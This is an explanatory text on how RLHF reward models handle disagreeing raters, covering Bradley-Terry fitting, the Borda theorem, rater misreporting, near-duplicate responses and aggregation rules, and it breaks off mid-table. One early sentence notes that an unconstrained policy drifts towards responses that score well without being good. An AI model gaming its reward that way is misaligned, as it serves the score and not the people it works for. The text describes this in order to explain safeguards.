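# Conditioning reward models on rater attributes versus aggregating to one objective

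## Preference data, reward models and raters who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. A developer shows people, called raters or annotators, pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model to predict their choices and trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Raters often disagree, and often neither side is mistaken. After a bereavement, for example, one person wants an answer that appeals to faith and another wants a secular one. The developer can fit one score to everybody's judgements, let the score depend on who the person is, or choose a rule for combining people's preferences. Where preferences conflict, this choice determines whose preferences the finished model follows.

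### How comparisons train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the three stages of training to statisticians. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes a model that can already predict the next word of a text and trains it to imitate answers that people have written. But good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct example to copy. Comparing two answers is much easier, so in the second stage raters compare answers and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. This model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict human preference. In the third stage, the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy, to earn high scores.

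Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a person asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the second. The resulting training example contains only the prompt, the winning response and the losing one. It omits whether the rater cared about the right name or liked the caution, and how much better she thought the answer was.

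To turn such records into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The developer fits r by making the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the preferred response's reward minus the other's.

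The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot fix a zero point, and a score of 2.3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible response. Training raises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started from:

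average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy will drift towards responses that score well without being good. Under ideal optimisation, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when β is large, even a small gap in reward shifts a lot of probability. With β at 10, a lead of 0.3 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 20. If the reward slightly favours some raters over others who disagree with them, the model's responses can therefore favour those raters strongly.

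### What the datasets record about raters

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater. Some datasets also omit this information. HH-RLHF, a widely used collection from the AI company Anthropic, pools about 169,000 comparisons without separating them by rater. Researchers who study disagreement need to link each judgement to its rater, and three datasets that preserve this link appear often in their work.

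Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant first completed a survey covering age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. The survey also asked how they used language models, how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity, what principles guided their own lives, and what "constitution" they would write for an AI. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, mostly about values or controversies, and scored the responses on a slider, recorded as 1 to 100. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised fine-tuning, two samples of 300 participants match the UK and US censuses, respectively, on age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample still skews White, Western and educated, and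 all participants speak English. The responses come from late-2023 models instructed to stay within 50 words.

The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is larger than PRISM. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. It records each rater's country, age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. The median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which helps when fitting a reward model to one person. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement over the same choice is visible. The paper also reports a separate, nationally representative survey of 15,000 people across the same five countries.

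That survey, which explains an unusual feature of the dataset, asked participants to choose among responses that the researchers had curated to express different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When four responses were sampled from a model in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and raters cannot show a preference for such responses if they never see them. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

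To test whether this matters for training, they had an AI judge relabel PRISM's prompts to favour one chosen value throughout, then trained models on the result. In most cases, models trained on PRISM's original responses beat their untrained versions on that value only slightly more often than chance. Most models trained on the deliberately varied responses won 70% to 90% of the time, though less often for secular values, which the models expressed anyway. The same judge labelled the data and scored the outcome, so its mistakes cannot explain the weak results with the original responses. Recording who the raters are is of little use if the responses do not differ on the points where raters disagree.

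*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings, rather than preferences, for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches, and a yes to any question counted as a verdict of unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The dataset records raters' gender, race or ethnicity, age group and country. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the larger part, also lists education.

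### Error, scales and values

Two raters who give different answers may include one who slipped, may be using a scale differently, or may want different things.

Raters often make errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Researchers can detect some errors by asking the same person the same question twice or by watching how people work. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 of their 123 American raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Error also limits how accurately a personalized reward model can predict a person's preferences. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat a person's self-consistency as the ceiling on that accuracy,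 and think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9.

A subtler problem is that raters use the same scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes raters who use only the ends of a severity scale and others who bunch their scores around a few values. Suppose two people both find reply B somewhat more harmful than reply A, but one scores A and B as 0 and 4 while the other scores them as 2 and 3. Averaging the scores gives the first person's opinion four times the weight of the second's, although they may feel the same. Converting the scores into comparisons removes this distortion, since both people pick B as more harmful, but it also discards how strongly each person feels. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly to keep that information, and accepted that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.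 The same trade-off arises whenever a rule has to weigh one person's strong preference against another's mild one.

The remaining disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. Some are too minor to call differences in values. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which examined disagreements in two preference datasets by hand, lists among the causes how a response is organised, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. Other differences go deeper, as in PRISM, where seven religious and seven irreligious people opened conversations with essentially the same question, whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was held fixed in this way.

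Even with excellent data, it can be hard to sort a real disagreement into these kinds. In DICES, the safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the 350 conversations, nearly always because the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The crowd may have missed harms that an expert would catch, or it may set a higher bar for "unsafe", which could reflect either a looser use of the word or a greater tolerance of risk. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere differences of belief from noise needs more work.

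A standard reward model does not separate inconsistency in each rater's choices from disagreement between raters. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour response A over B. Every rater might slightly prefer A and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose A and 40% always choose B. A Bradley-Terry model fits both cases with the same reward difference, about 0.41 in favour of A. Knowing who the rater is would not improve prediction in the first case but would make it perfect in the second. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not available to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity.

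### Raters, users and people affected

The people who train a model are seldom the people who use it, so a reward fitted to a few thousand raters has to stand in for the preferences of users it has no data on. Kirk and colleagues took the model that each of several groups of PRISM participants rated highest on average, then calculated how well it suited other groups. Small groups made worse choices for the population than large ones, and a group drawn only from men tended to leave everyone else less satisfied. In the American sample, panels of 100 white participants did at least as well for the population as representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off under them, which was not visible in the overall average. No model pleased everyone. When Americans were offered the most popular model beside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time.

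A model that matches its user's wishes perfectly can still behave badly towards people who are neither raters nor users. If a user asks for a message that demeans a colleague, for example, the colleague has a stake in the answer but no part in the conversation. DICES raters judged on behalf of such people when they considered whether a reply could lead to serious harm to individuals or groups. Kirk and colleagues also note that a participant's preferences may conflict with other people's interests.

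### Predicting preferences and deciding what to do

Predicting what each person prefers is an empirical task, and success is measured by held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that a reward model gets right. Accuracy cannot settle the separate question of what the model should do when people's preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues keep the two apart, calling the learning of diverse preferences an intermediate step and not recommending that models follow every preference they learn. Jury Learning, a system Xu and Jurgens describe, makes the division explicit by first predicting how individual annotators would vote, then letting whoever runs it choose a jury whose predicted votes count.

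Four approaches differ in how they predict raters' preferences and how they decide between preferences that conflict. A pooled reward, r(x, y), is one reward fitted to all raters' comparisons without their identities. It predicts preferences, but where raters conflict it also decides between them, by a rule close to an old voting method called the Borda count. A rater-conditioned reward, r(x, y, u), also takes information u about the person, such as an identity number, an age or a country, so the same response can score differently for different people. This helps with prediction but doesn't settle what u should be when the model knows nothing about its user. A mixture of rewards consists of several weighted reward functions, for instance one that describes 70% of people and another that describes 30%. An algorithm infers them from patterns of choice without knowing which function describes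 which rater. In the last approach, the developer first picks an aggregation rule, such as maximising average utility, and uses it to turn many people's preferences into one ranking, reward or policy. Utility here means how good a response is for each person, including how strongly they prefer it. A rater-conditioned reward or a mixture can supply the preferences that the rule needs.

In an example adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps students apply to college and can either mention a grant for students from poor families or leave it out. For illustration, suppose 80% of users are well off, and each loses 1 unit of utility from the mention because it is irrelevant to them. The other 20% are poor, and each gains 10 units because the grant may decide whether they can afford to go. Leaving the grant out gives everyone 0. The raters are a representative sample of the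 users, nobody makes mistakes, and the reward model receives the prompt and the two replies but not the student's income. Each comparison records which reply a student prefers but not how strongly, so the data don't show that the mention matters ten times as much to a poor student as to a rich one.

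## What a single pooled reward computes

In the college example, 80% of students prefer the reply that leaves out the grant. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons gives that reply a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so training steers the assistant towards leaving the grant out. But mentioning the grant has higher average utility, at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per student against 0 for leaving it out. Mentioning it is better on average whenever a poor student gains more than 4 units, but the fitted lead stays at 1.39 however large the gain.

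The pooled reward follows the majority when there are two responses, but it can go against the majority when there are three or more, because each response's reward depends on how it compares with all the others.

### The Borda theorem

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them. For pooled comparisons, a response's Borda score is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response drawn at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by this score. The proof below follows Halpern and colleagues, who trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

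Take one prompt with m responses. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model is free to give each response any score. Let p(a, c) be the share of raters who prefer a to c, so that p(a, c) + p(c, a) = 1. Then

Borda(a) = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ p(a, c), summed over every other response c.

The fit chooses the rewards r that minimise

L(r) = −Σ p(a, c) · log σ(r(a) − r(c)), summed over all ordered pairs.

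At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to each reward is zero. Only the pairs that include a depend on r(a). Because the derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), the pair a and c contributes σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c) to the slope, which is the predicted share minus the actual share. Setting the total to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c) = (m − 1) · Borda(a).

The fit may therefore get every single pair wrong, but each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one.

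Adding σ(0) = 1/2, the term for comparing a with itself, to both sides turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) is summed over all m responses c. The sum includes every response, so f is the same function for all of them. Each term strictly increases with t, so f does too. Therefore a has a higher reward than b exactly when a has a higher Borda score.

If one response won all its comparisons, its reward would grow without limit. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty, (λ/2) · r(a)², for each response. The penalty adds λt to f, but f is still an increasing function, so the ranking stays the same.

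### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern with five people choosing a colour. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner. Yet B has the highest Borda score, because everyone prefers it to C.

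| Case | A | B | C | A′ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rankings | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | B |
| C removed | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – | A |
| The 60% claim to rank A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | A |
| Near-copy A′ added, just below A | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | A |

With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, but the actual figure is 60% in both cases. The two errors cancel in A's average win rate. B's lead over A is only about 0.3, but the final stage of training can turn even that lead into a strong tendency to give B.

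Removing C makes A the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The ranking therefore depends partly on which responses the developer happened to show raters. It also depends on how often raters see each pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a population whose majority preferences form a cycle, where the comparisons in the dataset affect which response earns the highest reward.

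Developers sometimes collect several judgements of each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a reward to these choices ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, a voting method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A would then rank first with two wins, and the data would no longer show that 40% of raters put it last.

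### Misreporting

Raters who favour A can help it win by lying. If the whole 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.4 and A wins. A wins as long as more than a fifth of all raters lie this way. Voting theorists have long known that voters can benefit from ranking dishonestly under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference learning has the same problem.

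Raters who have an incentive to lie may not act on it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the incentive may shrink when voters know little about other people's preferences or the voting rule. Raters judging one pair at a time for a developer probably know little about either. An organised group that shared a goal and knew how the developer would use its judgements would be a more serious threat.

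Abandoning the pooled reward would not by itself solve this problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examined two methods designed for raters with different preferences and proved that both can be manipulated. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature no rater cares about. If raters give numerical scores, a developer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the median instead of the average, provided each rater only wants the result to be close to their own honest score. A rater who already scores a response below the median cannot lower the median by scoring it lower still.

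### Near-duplicates

Adding A′, a light rewording of A that everyone ranks just below the original, makes A the winner. A's score rises to 0.73 because every rater prefers it to A′, and B's falls to 0.60 because A′ is a second option that 60% of raters prefer to B. If raters instead choose at random between A and its copies, one copy does not change the winner, but three do, with each version of A scoring 0.54 and B scoring 0.52.

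Such copies are likely because language models write most of the responses that raters compare. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's outputs often cluster around a few kinds of answer, each in many wordings. The number of wordings may depend more on how the developer sampled responses than on what people want.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicate responses and propose a weighted version. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The weighted fit multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses.

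For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the copy and the original a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which beating a response from a crowded region counts for less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes any of the rewards.

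The weighted fit keeps B ahead when the four versions of A share A's original weight and raters choose between them at random. But the guarantee assumes that raters are nearly indifferent between near-copies. If everyone reliably ranks A′ below A, splitting A's weight equally between the two still leaves A slightly ahead of B.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted rewards barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that the test, which used one prompt and simulated raters, illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. A developer who uses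 the method must decide how to measure similarity. If the measure rates two answers with opposite values as similar because they share most of their words, the weighted fit will discount a difference that matters to people.

### Why comparisons cannot recover average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which the pooled reward ranks responses by average utility. A person's deviation is their utility for a response minus the average over everybody. These deviations must follow the same distribution for every response and be independent from one response to the next. The distribution must also meet a mild technical requirement, which bell-shaped and uniform distributions both do.

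If this holds and response a has a higher average utility than b, then a wins more than half of their direct comparisons. It also does at least as well as b against any third response, because its utilities are spread in the same way around a higher average. So a has the higher Borda score.

The grant example breaks the condition. If the assistant leaves the grant out, everyone gets 0, so nobody deviates from the average. If it mentions the grant, the average is 1.2 units, with well-off students 2.2 below it and poor students 8.8 above it. Disagreements about values will often break the condition too, since an answer that appeals to faith is likely to divide people more than a neutral one.

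It isn't enough for majorities to agree with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z:

| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The pooled reward puts Y first, even though in every pair most people prefer the response with the higher average utility. The Borda score depends only on where a response falls in each person's ranking. X is the favourite of 60% of people by a wide margin, but its score would be the same if they only slightly preferred it.

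No algorithm can always identify the response with higher average utility from pooled comparisons alone. Suppose half the population gains 3 units of utility from choosing response b over response a, and the other half loses 1. Average utility favours b by 1 unit. In a second population, half gain 1 unit from b and half lose 3, so average utility favours a by 1 unit. In both populations, b wins exactly half of the comparisons. An algorithm given only these pooled comparisons must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong for at least one of them however much data it has.

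One person's repeated choices can reveal how strongly they feel, since someone with a strong preference should choose the same way almost every time. Pooling choices from different people destroys this information. If two raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, A's pooled share is practically the same, 60%, whether both give A the lead of 0.41 mentioned earlier or one gives A a lead of 13.8 while the other gives B a lead of 1.39. In the second case, A's average lead is about 6.2. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with just two raters and two responses, the error of any algorithm can be arbitrarily large.

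Numerical ratings avoid this obstacle in principle. If raters could report their utilities on a common scale, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average utility of each response. In practice, raters may use the scale differently, so that one person's 80 is another's 60.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can score each response independently. Under that assumption, the pooled reward at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets a higher reward. Real reward models must also score responses that no rater has seen, so they calculate every score from the same set of parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that sharing parameters in this way can violate unanimity.

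Ge and colleagues study linear rewards. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. A reward model has this form when the developer trains only its last layer. They prove that, for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, the linear reward that minimizes the loss can reverse a preference that every rater shares, for some sets of responses and raters.

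In a numerical version of their construction, each response has two features, with D at (2, 1), E at (1, 1) and F at (0, 0). Sixty percent of raters prefer a higher sum of the two features, so they rank D, E, F. The other 40% care only about the first feature and prefer it low, so they rank F, E, D. The best-fitting reward for E is halfway between those for D and F. E's first feature is also halfway between theirs, so the fit puts a weight of about 0.27 on that feature and none on the second.

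We then add a near-copy of each response: D′ at (1.99, 1), E′ at (0.99, 1) and F′ at (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers F′ to F, the 60% because its features have a higher sum and the 40% because its first feature is lower. But the new fit still puts most of its weight on the first feature, about 0.26 against 0.02 for the second, so F′ scores about −0.002 while F scores 0. Weights that put F′ ahead would fit the comparisons between D, E and F less well, and misordering F and F′ adds almost nothing to the loss because they are so close together.

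In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards. It can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters are suitably bounded. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, when the architecture is fixed.

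Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the data. The difference between the two responses in a comparison has a direction and a length in feature space. Longer differences and more common directions have more influence on the fit. They proved that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, provided that at least two raters want different things. Without equal lengths, covering the directions evenly does not guarantee this. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more of them.

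Even with ideal data, the linear reward can depart from the majority's ranking, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether following the majority is always desirable. If 51% of raters want one thing and 49% another, strict majority rule gives the 51% everything, and a small shift in numbers would reverse the result, so a developer might prefer a compromise.

Other researchers replace the loss function. Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats. They fill the ranking from the top and allow only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026) instead expresses the requirements as linear inequalities that a standard solver can handle. Any solution to the first set respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority ranking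 where majority preferences form a consistent one. A second set also guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first.

It is unclear how much these failures matter in practice. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, and Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. The proofs also use reversed pairs whose two responses are very close together, so they don't show that a reward model would reverse a unanimous preference between plainly different answers.

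### The case for pooling

B's win in the three-response example is defensible, because 40 per cent of raters put A last, while everyone ranks B first or second. If an assistant must give everyone the same answer, it is reasonable to choose one that nobody strongly objects to, and the Borda count tends to favour such answers. The usual criticism, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of this loss function, not only because developers trained them to be cautious.

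Ignoring the strength of preferences can also protect people. Maximising average utility helps the poor students in the grant example, but it would also let a small group of fanatics outweigh everyone else if they cared enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Whether a Condorcet winner can lose also depends on how developers collect comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF selects a Condorcet winner, if one exists, when a single person labels each comparison. In the three-response example, however, the whole population judges every pair.

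Pooling also needs less information. The developer doesn't have to record anyone's religion, politics or income, and the reward cannot score a response differently because of the user's group. The developer also doesn't have to record which comparisons came from the same person, but without that record some voting rules are unavailable. For example, counting how many raters put each response first requires linking each person's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points according to a response's position in each person's ranking, only the Borda count can work from pooled shares alone.

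Pooling loses little when raters largely agree. If everyone ranks the responses in the same order, an unrestricted pooled reward and average utility both reproduce that order. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have worked well on tasks of this kind. For a question such as who the South African president is, a reward that depended on the rater would mostly add overhead.

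## Choosing an aggregation rule on purpose

A developer who fits one reward model to pooled preferences adopts an aggregation rule close to the Borda count, usually without deciding to. Developers can instead decide first what counts as a good outcome when people disagree, then collect data that can identify it. The main proposals are to maximise average utility, do the best possible for the worst-off group, follow majorities, or give each opinion a share of the answers proportional to its support.

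In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The pooled reward is highest for B, but a majority prefers A. Either could have the higher average utility.

### Average utility

If group g makes up a share w(g) of the population and gets utility u(g, y) from response y, the average utility of y is

W(y) = Σ w(g) · u(g, y), summed over all groups.

Both cases in this table fit the rankings in the example:

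| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: utility for the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1: utility for the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Case 1: average utility | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Case 2: utility for the 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: utility for the 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Case 2: average utility | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

In the first case, B wins because the 60% hardly mind getting B instead of A, while A is useless to the 40%. In the second, A wins because the 60% badly want it and the 40% would be content with anything.

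To use this rule, a developer therefore needs to know how strongly people feel, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) fit a separate reward for each rater, then combine the rewards using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They also propose collecting richer feedback by having each rater divide 100% among the candidate answers instead of picking one.

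Neither method by itself makes the strength of preferences comparable between people. When a Bradley-Terry reward is fitted to one person's choices, more consistent choices produce larger reward differences, so a careful rater will seem to care more than a careless one who feels just as strongly.

Average utility also doesn't reflect how the benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the first scores higher under Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

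### The worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) put the interests of the worst-off group first, because a pooled reward can neglect a minority's preferences. In one film-review experiment, the majority of simulated raters wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, but the model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews without regard to length. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far such a model falls short of the best one for a given group. The bound rises as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

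Their method sorts raters into groups according to their choices, fits a reward r_g for each group, and trains the policy to maximise

the smallest, over groups g, of the average of r_g(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Once the algorithm has found a group, the group's size no longer matters. This protects small minorities, but it also lets a small loss to one group outweigh a large gain to another. In the grant example, leaving the grant out gives everyone 0, while mentioning it gives poor students 10 and well-off students −1. The lowest group score is 0 without the grant and −1 with it, so the rule leaves the grant out.

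A closely related rule, minimising the largest regret of any group, instead favours mentioning the grant. A group's regret is the gap between what it gets and the best it could have had. Leaving the grant out gives poor students a regret of 10, while mentioning it gives well-off students a regret of 1. If the assistant may choose its reply at random, under this rule it mentions the grant ten times out of eleven.

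Both rules are meant to protect whoever does worst, but they compare people differently. With these numbers, the worst-off rule treats silence as equally good for rich and poor students, while the regret rule treats the two groups as equally well off when each gets its favourite reply. Comparisons between replies cannot show which view is right, because they do not fix a zero point for anyone's utility.

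### Which combinations comparisons can support

The missing zero point causes trouble even if a developer knows which group every rater belongs to. Suppose the fitting procedure adds 2 to both of the well-off students' scores. This doesn't change the choices the scores predict. Well-off students now score silence at 2 and the mention at 1, while poor students still score them at 0 and 10. The lowest score is 0 for silence and 1 for the mention, so the worst-off rule switches to mentioning the grant.

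Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) generalize this observation in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They consider rules that score a response by combining the rewards that different types of people assign to it. Under mild conditions, only an affine rule, which is a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant, can give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. Adding 2 to one group's reward for every response changes all the weighted sums by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The worst-off rule, which takes the minimum reward, and Nash welfare, which takes the product, lack this property and are therefore excluded.

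This result concerns what can be inferred from choices. It doesn't show that caring about the worst-off is incoherent. A developer with another reason to fix the zero point, such as an agreement that a refusal to answer is worth 0 to everyone, could still apply the worst-off rule. The result doesn't cover the regret rule, because regret also depends on a group's rewards for other responses. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights as the natural default, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

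Even with equal weights, anonymous comparisons are not enough to find the average, so Shirali and colleagues examine what else a developer would need to record. The least demanding option is to know that the same person made two judgements. Let m be the average reward difference between two responses and V the variance of that difference across people. The share of people who choose the first response is then approximately

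σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training leaves out the second term. Paired judgements make it possible to estimate V. If every rater chooses A over B 60% of the time, the same person will choose A twice in 36% of cases. If 60% of raters always choose A and the rest never do, the figure is 60%. The excess over 36% measures how much people differ. Raters need not judge the same pair twice, because a model can learn to predict joint choices from pairs of different questions. The correction is approximate, but it reduces the bias.

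A more demanding option is to have someone of every type judge every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one type's odds of choosing y over y′ are e raised to the difference between its rewards for y and y′. If the types choose independently, the odds of all choosing y rather than all choosing y′ are e raised to the sum of those differences. A developer can therefore recover the average reward by training only on unanimous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. To avoid discarding data, a developer can fit a reward for each type, average them, and use the average to relabel the comparisons.

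The researchers tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous judgements matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous judgements. For policies trained without a reward model, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The unanimous method needed more judgements, because the researchers redrew the three judgements for each comparison until all three agreed.

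They also used public opinion surveys to examine how often the default rule depends on the developer's choice of comparisons. They estimated rewards for American political groups from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The ranking by average reward does not depend on those frequencies.

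### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A developer who doubts that anyone can compare utilities between people may prefer to follow majorities. Doing so is simple when one response beats every other, as A does in the three-response example. But majorities can also form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
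|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

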